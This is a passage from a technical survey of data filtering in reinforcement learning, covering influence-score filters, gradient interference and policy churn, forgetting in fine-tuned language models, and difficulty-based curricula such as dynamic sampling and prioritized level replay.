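If the remaining scores are 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4 and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 2.25. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on GSM8K and on a set of olympiad physics problems.

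| Model | GSM8K, PPO | GSM8K, I-PPO | Physics, PPO | Physics, I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 40.3 | 46.1 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62.0 | 68.4 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.1 | 69.9 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.7 | 73.4 | 15.5 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 55.7 | 68.3 | 16.1 | 21.6 |

When the model answered each question eight times and only the most common answer counted, the gains on GSM8K were smaller, at 1.7 to 4.2 points. Shu and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons, which also included a set of everyday reasoning questions and a third way of scoring. However, their error bars come from five runs of an already trained model, so they show how much the sampled answers vary but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

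I-PPO also finished training sooner on the two datasets where the paper compares training time. Scoring slowed the early steps, taking 0.12 seconds per answer, or about a minute per buffer. Updates then became shorter as more answers had negative scores, and training ended when no answers with positive scores remained. Part of the time saving therefore comes from this stopping rule. The comparison doesn't show how soon each method reached a given accuracy.

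The main difficulty in interpreting I-PPO's results is that it has information plain PPO lacks. PPO learns only from whether its answers are right, while I-PPO also favours answers whose updates make human solutions more likely. It could therefore gain by indirectly imitating those solutions, even if none of the answers it drops would have harmed ordinary training. Halving the validation set lowered performance, which suggests that the human data matters. A fairer comparison would also train PPO directly on the same solutions. IIF and RINSE avoid this problem because their standards of comparison come from the agent's own experience.

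Shu and colleagues tested random filtering, which lowered performance. Keeping the filter but weighting all remaining answers equally also lowered it, so some of the benefit comes from the weights.

They then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to look for flawed reasoning in answers with correct final results. Its labels matched human labels in 93 of 100 checked cases. For LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics, 2.1 per cent of the correct answers with negative scores used faulty logic, compared with 0.8 per cent of those with positive scores. Skipped steps were more common than faulty logic in both groups, occurring in 27 per cent of the answers with negative scores and 11 per cent of those with positive scores.

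The filter catches some of the mistakes that a reward for the final answer would reinforce. It also discards a lot of sound reasoning, since GPT-4o found no flaw in about 70 per cent of the correct answers that LLaMA's filter rejected. Some of the "shortcuts" were also fine. For example, one rejected answer went straight from the facts that a shop has 14 cats and three dogs for every two cats to the conclusion that it has 21 dogs. Such answers may score badly because they are shorter than the human solutions.

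### How size enters the score

A dot product depends on size as well as direction. If $\varphi$ is the angle between a sample's gradient $g$ and the target's gradient $t$, then

$$g \cdot t = |g|\,|t| \cos\varphi$$

If the target has length 1, a gradient of length 10 at 95 degrees to it has a score of −0.87. A gradient of length 1 at 150 degrees has the same score, although it points almost directly away from the target.

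The sign of the score depends only on the angle, so dropping every negative record filters purely by direction. Dropping the most negative records first also takes size into account, because it removes large misdirected updates before small ones. This worked much better in LunarLander than dropping every negative record, so size seems to matter there, but only among records that already point the wrong way. IIF and RINSE keep large updates that point in the right direction, which a filter on size alone would remove, and I-PPO gives them extra weight.

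Very large gradients can also corrupt the scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn overestimates the influence of such outliers. When samples are scored against the average gradient of their own buffer, an outlier also changes that average. Suppose 63 of 64 samples have an average gradient of 0.3 along some direction and the last has a gradient of −30. The overall average is then −0.17, so the outlier gets a positive score and the filter keeps it. With the same outlier in a buffer of 2,048, the average stays positive and the filter removes the outlier. For small batches, it therefore helps to limit gradient size as well as filter by direction.

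Zhu and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between gradients as the score, so gradient size has no effect. Their method, CROPI, selects questions instead of answers. Before training, the starting model answers every question several times. CROPI later reuses those answers to estimate each question's gradient for the current policy. At each stage, it trains on the 10% of questions whose gradients align best with those of a validation set.

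With CROPI, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 69.5 per cent on the two target tests after 500 steps, while training on all the questions took 1,000 steps to reach 69.4. By the paper's measure, training was 2.66 times as fast per step. That figure excludes the compute used to generate answers in advance, and on four other tests the method scored slightly lower after the same 500 steps. CROPI shows that direction without size can guide selection, though it relies on a validation set, as I-PPO does.

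*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) gives a reason for caution about all these scores. Nautiyal rewarded a small language model early in training for writing a nonsense word, then tested whether gradient scores could identify the training data responsible for the habit. They found the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no target, did as well or better in two of three runs.

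Scores for individual answers were unstable. After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked an answer with the habit above one without it, where chance is 0.5.

| Training run | Direction | Size alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

When he generated new answers from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The experiment used GRPO instead of PPO and tested whether scores can trace a habit to its source, which is harder than finding records that slow learning. It still shows that a dot product's success is weak evidence that direction was responsible.

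Neither IIF nor RINSE has been compared with a filter that drops the same number of records by gradient size alone. Hu's and Liu's groups both compared their filters with random dropping, which rules out smaller batches as the source of the benefit, but the benefit could still come from removing large gradients. Until someone runs that test, their results support removing misdirected updates of any size, but give little support to the broader idea that limiting how far each sample moves the policy will speed up learning.

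## How one update damages other behaviour

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that improves behaviour in one situation can worsen it in others. Researchers call this interference. The agent must then use more experience to relearn what it already knew. Filtering out such an update gives up the improvement but avoids the relearning, which can save time overall.

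### Catastrophic interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case in 1989, which they called catastrophic interference. They taught a small network sums involving the number one, then sums involving two, and the second round of training largely erased what the network had learned in the first. In a 1999 review, Robert French attributed this to overlap, since a network stores everything in the same weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise, but it also lets new learning overwrite old.

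In supervised learning, engineers can reduce the problem by shuffling old and new examples together. This is harder in reinforcement learning because consecutive records come from the same part of a task and contain little information about the rest. The data also change with the policy. For example, an agent that learns to leave the first room of a game starts to collect experience from later rooms. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two rooms. The agent keeps its performance in the first room while it learns in the second because it represents each room with completely separate features, which ordinary neural networks do not do.

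Replay mixes old experience with new, but this only partly solves the problem. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tracked which stages of Montezuma's Revenge their agent sampled from its replay buffer. Early in training, nearly all the samples came from the first stage. After longer training, the sampling swung between stages. The agent used prioritized replay, which can worsen interference by concentrating training on whichever stage currently has large TD errors.

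### Measuring interference

The dot product behind influence scores also measures interference. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the agent's performance in two situations. A small step that improves $B$ changes performance in $A$ by

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla J_B) - J_A(\theta) \approx \eta \, \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_B$$

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) measures interference between two situations by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is negative when learning in one situation harms performance in the other and positive when it helps. The amount of harm also depends on the step size.

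Suppose an agent spends 90 per cent of its time in situation A and 10 per cent in situation B. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ for A and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for B, so their dot product is −0.6. A small update moves the weights by 0.1 along A's gradient, which raises performance in A by 0.1 and lowers it in B by 0.06. A large update moves the weights by 1 along B's gradient, which raises performance in B by 1 and lowers it in A by 0.6.

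| Change since the start | Situation A | Situation B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five small updates for A | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.42 |
| After one large update for B | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.02 |

The large update was correct for B, but it erased all five small gains. The agent needs more than five further small updates to recover them. Dropping the large update would have preserved those gains, but performance in B would have stayed below its starting level.

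If B's gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the same large update would improve both situations and raise expected reward by 0.64.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single gradient step on a batch of only 32 transitions changes a DQN-style agent's preferred action in about 10 per cent of situations in Atari games. They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

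At this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each situation. By comparison, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times. Churn continued at about 5 per cent per update late in training, when performance had stopped changing, which means that much of it does not improve the policy.

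Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a first-order formula for the side effect of one transition on the predicted value of another action $\bar a$ in another situation $\bar s$:

$$\Delta Q(\bar s, \bar a) \approx \eta \, \delta \; \nabla Q(\bar s, \bar a) \cdot \nabla Q(s, a)$$

If the two gradients stay the same, a TD error $\delta$ ten times as large changes the other prediction ten times as much. If two actions have nearly equal values, even a small change can reverse their ranking.

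To find the cause of churn, Schaul's group trained an agent normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the setup at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the data, and also when they replaced the moving targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze all but the last layer of the network. They concluded that churn probably needs both a deep network, in which any update can affect every situation, and noisy updates. If so, a filter that removes noise should reduce churn, but they did not test this.

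Churn can also be useful, because the agent tries different actions as its preferences change. In many games, the agents learned well without deliberately random actions. Performance sometimes fell when they acted with an older copy of the network, which removed most of the churn from their behaviour. Removing both the random actions and the churn made performance collapse in most games.

However, exploration needs much less churn than these agents produce. Refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. It should therefore be possible to remove a lot of churn without losing much exploration.

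### Ray interference and learning plateaus

Interference does more lasting harm when poor performance in a situation also reduces what the agent can learn there. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues call this combination ray interference. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. The policy has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours the first action everywhere. The shared weight keeps the cosine between the gradients for the two situations at −0.5.

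Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, and let $x = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $y = J_2(1-J_2)$. If the policy follows the exact gradient of the total reward, the two probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2x^2 - xy, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2y^2 - xy$$

With $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, the first probability rises at a rate of 0.10 and the second falls at a rate of 0.006. The agent improves in the situation where it already does better and gets worse in the other, even though there is no noise and the total reward is rising.

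Once the agent has mastered the first situation, it has to learn the second from a very low starting point. At $J_1 = 0.99$ and $J_2 = 0.01$, the total reward rises more than 600 times as slowly as when both probabilities are 0.5. The agent rarely tries the correct action in the second situation, so it seldom gets the reward that would reinforce that action. This appears as a long plateau on a learning curve.

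With eight situations, the agent often learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The researchers suggest this is partly because a step that helps with the new situation harms behaviour already learned for the others, and the next step mostly repairs that damage. As a result, only changes that leave the old behaviour intact last.

The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, which removes the interference. They also disappeared with supervised learning and with data from a policy that chose actions at random. In both cases, the training data often includes the correct action, however poor the learner's own policy is. A filter that keeps only data close to the current policy could therefore make these plateaus worse by removing examples of the correct action in situations where the policy is weak.

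### Interference within a single game

Fedus and colleagues tested whether interference holds agents back in real games. They used Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, including prioritized replay. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of Rainbow with an exploration bonus got stuck at a score of about 6,600. The researchers then started a second agent, with a separate network, at the point where the first had stopped. It reached scores of up to 14,500.

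The first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so a lack of exploration does not explain the plateau. Training the agent for longer or giving it a larger network did not get it past the plateau either. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the agent could not learn the later part of the game without damaging the behaviour that got it there.

Across the Atari games, adding a second agent raised Rainbow's score by a median of 25 per cent and improved it in 75 per cent of the games. For plain DQN, the median gain was 17 per cent. Training a single Rainbow agent for twice as long, or 200 million extra frames, raised the median by only 3.3 per cent, and adding a second agent matched that gain within 5 million frames. The effect of doubling the network's size is less clear, since the main text reports a 7.4 per cent gain and the appendix reports none.

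The second agent began every episode at the best point the first had reached, which also gave it an advantage unrelated to interference. When it started from a range of high-scoring points instead, the median gain fell to 11.9 per cent.

A more direct test was to train the network on one segment of a game and measure the TD errors in the others. In Pong, learning one segment usually reduced the errors elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Breakout, learning later segments did more harm to earlier ones than the reverse. Dropping an update because of its side effects therefore makes more sense in some games than in others.

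### Limiting the damage without dropping data

PPO's clipping applies only to the samples in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that an update can push the policy out of the trust region in other situations, including ones it has just trained on. Suppose training raises an action's importance ratio to 1.15, and a later update for different situations raises the action's probability by another 15 per cent. The ratio is then 1.32, above the usual limit of 1.2, even though the later batch didn't include that action.

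Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch, separate from the one used for learning. For the policy, the penalised objective is

$$J(\phi_t, B_{\text{train}}) - \lambda \, L(\phi_t, B_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\phi_t$ is the policy network's current weights, $L$ measures how far its outputs on the reference batch $B_{\text{ref}}$ have moved since the previous update, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent still learns from every sample in the training batch $B_{\text{train}}$.

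CHAIN reduced churn, and in most of the robot-control tasks it made PPO learn more from the same experience and reach higher final rewards. The gains were large for bigger networks, which produced more churn. With layers four times as wide and ten million steps of experience, CHAIN raised the final reward on Ant from 3,014 to 4,917 and on Humanoid from 2,998 to 4,831. Reducing churn in the policy often helped the algorithms TD3 and SAC too, but reducing it in the value network helped only slightly.

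Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*, limit changes to the weights instead. DQN uses two copies of its value network. The online network learns at every update, and the target network is an older copy that supplies the values for the TD error. The modified agent, DQN Pro, pulls the online weights $w$ towards the target weights $\theta$:

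$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\alpha}{\tilde c}\,(w - \theta) - \alpha \nabla h$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the squared TD error, and $\tilde c$ sets the strength of the pull. With the paper's values of $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\tilde c = 0.2$, each update closes a two-thousandth of the gap. If the target stays fixed and later gradients don't reinforce the change, about 37 per cent of the gap remains after 2,000 updates. A change caused by a single unusual batch therefore mostly fades unless many other batches support it, in which case it can last.

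On 55 Atari games with five random seeds, DQN Pro's pull toward the target network raised rewards during training and at the end. DQN Pro reached median human performance after 120 million frames. Amazon Science's *In reinforcement learning, slower networks can learn faster*, an account by one of the researchers, reports a 40 per cent relative gain over Rainbow. The networks moved less between copies but gained reward faster, and the method didn't drop any data.

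Poorly tuned baselines do not seem to explain the result. DQN Pro beat DQN at every tested target-update setting. In four games, the researchers also tried lowering DQN's learning rate as more time passed since the last copy to the target network. This helped DQN, but DQN Pro was still better. A lower learning rate slows every change, whereas DQN Pro's pull toward the target network grows with the distance between the two networks.

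Asadi and colleagues attribute the benefit to reducing noise rather than interference. In their theory, the pull shrinks the error in each update by a factor of $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull, but it also shrinks the useful change. Without noise, the best value of $\beta$ is zero. In a small planning problem, the best strength increased as they added noise, and pulling too strongly made results worse.

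Less interference may still have contributed, because the researchers found that limiting changes in the weights worked far better than limiting changes in predicted values. They suggest that a limit on values applies only to the sampled batch, while a limit on weights applies to every situation. They did not measure how much damage each update did elsewhere.

### Forgetting in language models

Training a language model on a new task can damage anything it learned before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better, even without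 a penalty on KL divergence.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a toy image task, a curve based on this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

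Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts from tasks with several right answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers a total of 0.6. Reinforcing whichever correct answers it samples tends to keep their proportions, so they end up with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is 0.92. If a supervised dataset contains only the second answer, the model must learn to give that answer every time, and the divergence is 2.30. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training finds the fully correct policy with the smallest such divergence.

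Two experiments support this account. In the toy task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Two methods that trained on a fixed set of answers caused more, including one that also used wrong answers. Forgetting therefore depended more on the source of the answers than on whether training included wrong answers.

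Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team found a similar pattern in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). One reinforcement-learning recipe left the model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83 per cent of positions, and another at more than 98 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

Reinforcement learning can still cause considerable damage. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on a single problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but lowered its success on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. The order of training can also matter. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. With the order reversed, the loss on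 mathematics was 1.3 points.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that problems in the same training set interfered with one another. As training went on, the model became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce the correct solutions the starting model had found for other problems. After about 300 steps, it solved fewer problems than the starting model when given 256 attempts at each. Problems that the starting model could already solve reliably dominated the learning, as in ray interference. Neither PPO's clipping nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented this.

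### Evidence for filters

Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that filters which keep a policy close to its starting point should reduce forgetting. But most of the trust-region filters above limit only the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. The study also didn't test reinforcement learning with off-policy data, where those filters have most of their effect. The link between influence filtering and reduced forgetting is also indirect, because the speed-ups that Hu and colleagues found don't measure how much of the gain came from protecting behaviour in other situations.

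*POPE* (2026) provides a small, direct test of leaving data out. A model trained on a hard problem together with an unrelated easy one learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. Adding a closely related easy problem instead slightly sped up learning, so leaving out the unrelated problem helped because it conflicted with the hard one, not because it was easy.

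Nguyen and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole datasets. Their method, SELF, trains only on problems that the model is unlikely to solve, and it increased the share of problems solved within many attempts. SELF also adds a non-standard KL penalty to preserve earlier behaviour, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

Yang and colleagues directly measured interference between tokens. In their puzzle experiments, giving rare tokens less weight made updates much less likely to move common tokens in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that limiting a few large gradients can protect other behaviour, although their method weakens updates instead of dropping them.

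*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on expert answers before reinforcement learning. Some of these answers contain tokens that the model itself would rarely produce. Such tokens have large gradients, so the model fits the expert data quickly but loses some of its general ability. Clipping their updates reduced forgetting outside the training tasks by 11.54 per cent. After reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned with clipping performed 7.09 per cent better on tasks that required them to act as agents than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

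Clipping makes the model adapt to the expert data more gradually, but gives it a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In that stage the model has to find good answers for itself, so abilities lost during fine-tuning can limit what it learns. The reported gain is in final performance, and doesn't show how many rollouts the better start saved. The clipped tokens were off-policy, since experts wrote them. Clipping could have a different effect on rare tokens that the model samples during reinforcement learning, some of which are the first sign of a better answer.

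## Choosing tasks by difficulty and postponing the rest

A filter can also act on whole tasks. Curriculum learning means choosing or ordering training tasks by difficulty, traditionally from easy to hard. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, a question's difficulty is the share of attempts that fail, and it changes as the model learns. A question that produces no gradient now may produce one a few hundred steps later, so a filter can postpone it instead of discarding it for good.

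### Which questions produce a gradient

In GRPO, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has only zero advantages. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1/2$. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that a model needs $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average to get both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

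| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group in eight attempts | Outcome variance | Average attempts needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 0.09 | 10.1 |
| 30% or 70% | 94.2% | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 3 |

Groups without a gradient are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a model with 1.7 billion parameters try 37,970 mathematics questions eight times each before training. It never solved 34.3 per cent of them and always solved 17.1 per cent. When training drew questions at random, 48 per cent of groups had zero advantage with eight attempts per question, and 31 per cent did with 32 attempts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of groups had no gradient in a set of simulated household tasks, where generating attempts took about 95 per cent of the training time.

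### Refilling the batch

Dropping groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect removes no gradient, unless the recipe includes a KL penalty, which acts on every answer. Suppose a batch has 16 questions and eight of them give mixed groups. Averaging over only those eight doubles the length of the mean gradient, as doubling the learning rate would, but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The benefit comes from refilling the batch to 16 mixed groups, which halves the variance compared with averaging over eight and so allows a larger step under the bias and variance condition.

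*DAPO* calls this refilling dynamic sampling. It was the last of five changes and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest single increase. With it, the run also reached the same score sooner, though the paper gives no figure for the speed-up.

Koyluoglu counted every answer, including those in discarded groups, and tuned the learning rate for each method. The table shows accuracy on 500 unseen problems after 250 steps, averaged over two runs. The untrained model scored 37.5.

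| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, 8 per step | 16,000 | 40.2 |
| Random questions, 16 per step | 32,000 | 41.4 |
| Never-solved and always-solved questions removed before training | 16,000 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic sampling | 34,280 | 42.5 |
| Koyluoglu's curriculum | 16,000 | 42.3 |

The second row is the fairest comparison for dynamic sampling. About half of random groups are mixed, so a random batch of 16 questions contains roughly as many mixed groups as a refilled batch of eight. Doubling the random batch produced about half of dynamic sampling's gain. The remaining 1.1-point difference could be noise, since single runs varied by about 0.8 points.

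Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75. After that, training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it and took more computation.

### Keeping only questions of medium difficulty

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) filtered more strictly in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Their model wrote 16 answers to each question, and they kept a question only if the share of correct answers fell within a chosen range. They continued generating until the batch was full. The table gives the average score of a three-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks.

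| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those with no right answers | 24.9 |
| All except those with only right answers | 24.2 |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3 |
| 20 to 80 per cent right | 29.8 |
| 30 to 70 per cent right | 30.1 |
| 40 to 60 per cent right | 29.9 |

The second and third rows suggest how noisy these scores are. Those two filters should have made little difference, because the groups they dropped could get a gradient only from the extra rewards for format and language. Yet the scores fell by 1.4 and 2.1 points. The one-point gain from keeping only mixed groups is therefore weak evidence, but the gains of more than three points from the narrower bands are harder to attribute to noise. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with the 30 to 70 per cent band.

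With the narrowest band, the smaller model passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in fewer than half as many steps. Filtering also saved elapsed time, but the narrowest band needed many more rollouts to fill a batch and could make training take longer overall. This band keeps only questions that the model answers correctly seven, eight or nine times out of 16. Even an ideal question, which the model has exactly a 50 per cent chance of solving on each attempt, falls in that range in only 55 per cent of groups.

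Bae and colleagues justify the focus on medium difficulty with the KL divergence of the starting policy from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. They give $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$ as a lower bound, but it is really an approximation for strong penalties. The exact divergence is

$$\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 0.120, slightly below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 4.3 for a question the model solves half the time and 5.3 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. By this measure the model has more left to learn from the hard question, but that question rarely produces a gradient.

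### Predicting difficulty before generating answers

Koyluoglu's curriculum saves rollouts by choosing questions before the model answers them:

1. Before training, it sorts the questions into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right.
2. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how much rewards vary within a group, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. To choose a question, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and takes a question from the bin with the highest value. This technique is called Thompson sampling.
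4. After each step, it updates the estimates for the bins it used and raises the uncertainty for the others, so it eventually tries them again.

The share of groups with zero advantage fell from 46 to 11 per cent. The curriculum nearly matched dynamic sampling's accuracy with less than half as many answers. On programming tasks, it matched random selection's best accuracy with 63 per cent as many answers.

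These counts exclude the initial sorting, which required 303,760 answers, as many as 19 of the training runs in the table. Dynamic sampling generated 18,280 more answers per run than the curriculum, so the curriculum reduces the total only if about 17 or more runs share the same sorting. The accuracy gain also fell from 2.0 to 0.5 points when Koyluoglu doubled the rank of the adapter, the small set of added weights that training adjusts.

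Across ten combinations of questions per step and answers per question, the gain from the curriculum had almost no correlation with how many dead groups it removed. The curriculum helped more when each step included a wider mix of difficulty levels, but deliberately widening the mix helped much less than this pattern predicted.

Rewards with partial credit weaken the case for this kind of selection. On a financial research task with partial credit, only 1 per cent of groups had identical rewards. The curriculum matched the final score of random selection using 45 per cent as many rollouts, but this was a single run, and training for longer did not improve the score further.

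### Larger updates instead of smaller ones

Difficulty filters often do the opposite of conservative filtering, because they select tasks that produce larger updates. In the groups that Koyluoglu's curriculum chose, the sum of absolute advantages was 1.7 to 2.0 times that in randomly chosen groups. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, the norm of the gradient from a question is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards.

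The largest total advantage does not come from the group with the most extreme single answer. In a group of $G$ answers of which a share $q$ is right, the absolute advantages add up to

$$2G\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

With 16 answers, the total push from a group is 7.7 if one is right and 16 if eight are right. But the single right answer has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each of the eight. The 30 to 70 per cent band that Bae and colleagues used allows no advantage above 1.5. Such a filter therefore raises the total push from a group and removes the most extreme individual advantages, which are a known source of noise.

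Larger updates did not generally require a lower learning rate. With eight questions and eight answers per question, the best rate for Koyluoglu's curriculum was eight times the best rate for random selection. With four questions and 32 answers each, it was half the best rate for random selection. Difficulty-based selection and conservative filtering both skip experience that would be uninformative or misleading for the current policy but might be useful to a different one.

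### Searching for rare successes

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that because dynamic sampling gives every question the same number of attempts, it discards most hard questions and concentrates training on medium ones. It proposes spending more attempts on hard questions instead. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) does this within a fixed budget. In its example, four questions share 16 attempts: the two that quickly give mixed results get two each, and the other two get five and seven.

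Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, combine extra attempts with a filter and a replay buffer:

1. The model answers each question five times.
2. If every answer is wrong, it tries 20 more times with more random sampling.
3. The filter drops all the wrong answers from this second round, which make up more than 95 per cent of its output, and keeps any right ones.
4. A buffer stores answers with large advantages, and the model trains on them again every five steps.

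If one of the 20 extra answers is right, its advantage is 4.4 and each wrong answer's is −0.23. The filter therefore removes many small updates and keeps a large, surprising one. This is nearly the opposite of what a conservative filter does, although both can reduce noise.

On a set of geometry problems, the method raised a model's accuracy from 38.4 to 55.2 per cent, compared with 50.8 for GRPO and 49.1 for DAPO. Its lead over GRPO was 4.5 points on these problems, and its average lead on four broader benchmarks was 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues report a 36.5 per cent advantage over GRPO because they compare the two methods' improvements over the starting model. Each step took 1.35 times as long as with GRPO, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

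The filter and the replay buffer both mattered. When Wang and colleagues kept the wrong answers, the training score rose quickly but test accuracy barely improved. Without replay, the method did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single update on a rare success makes the model less certain without making the new solution reliable, so the model must be trained on that solution several times.

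### Postponing tasks or discarding them

Prioritized level replay is a scheme for returning to tasks in games that can generate many different levels. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score each level by the average absolute advantage in the agent's latest attempt. If a level is far too hard, the agent always fails, the value network correctly predicts failure, and the score is low. Once the agent has learned useful skills elsewhere, it starts to succeed sometimes and the score rises. The probability of replaying level $l$ is

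$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}(l) + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}(l)$$

$P_{\text{score}}$ favours levels with high scores, and $P_{\text{stale}}$ favours levels the agent has not played for a long time. In the main experiments, $\rho$ was 0.1 and $P_{\text{score}}$ was proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{10}$, so the top-ranked level received 99.9 per cent of the score-based draws. The agent therefore replayed the other levels almost entirely because of the staleness term. Without that term, a score could stay out of date indefinitely. The method improved results only when it used both terms.

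On 16 games, agents trained with this method scored 28 per cent higher on new levels than agents given the same amount of training on randomly selected levels. In a difficult maze task, the method began to favour harder levels only after about 4,000 updates. A rule that permanently removed low-scoring levels early could have discarded levels that the agent needed later.

A later version of the method learned from even less of its data. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) used new random levels only to compute scores and updated the policy only on replayed levels. In a driving game, this halved the number of gradient updates, yet the agent did significantly better on replicas of Formula One tracks than with the original method. The agent still had to play the new levels, so the change reduced updates but not the amount of experience collected.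 The theory behind the change is that training on random levels can pull the policy away from behaviour that works across all levels. The theory's guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the researchers did not prove that it does.

Permanently removing a level is less risky when the game can keep producing similar ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a version with a fixed-size buffer that discards low-scoring new levels. With a fixed set of questions, a filter can't replace what it removes. One method Koyluoglu describes for training phone-operating agents removes tasks after repeated failure over several passes through the data. But a study of search agents kept such tasks, and about a fifth of all queries went from identical rewards to mixed ones during training.

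Filters that judge difficulty during training can bring questions back at the right time. Bae and colleagues' filter prioritised the questions it had tried least often, including those it had rejected. Its batches became harder over time by the starting model's standards, while the model in training still solved about half of the questions. Training with this filter and a band of 20 to 80 per cent gave a score of 29.8. Filtering once before training gave 26.3 when the starting model judged difficulty and 28.4 when a stronger model did.

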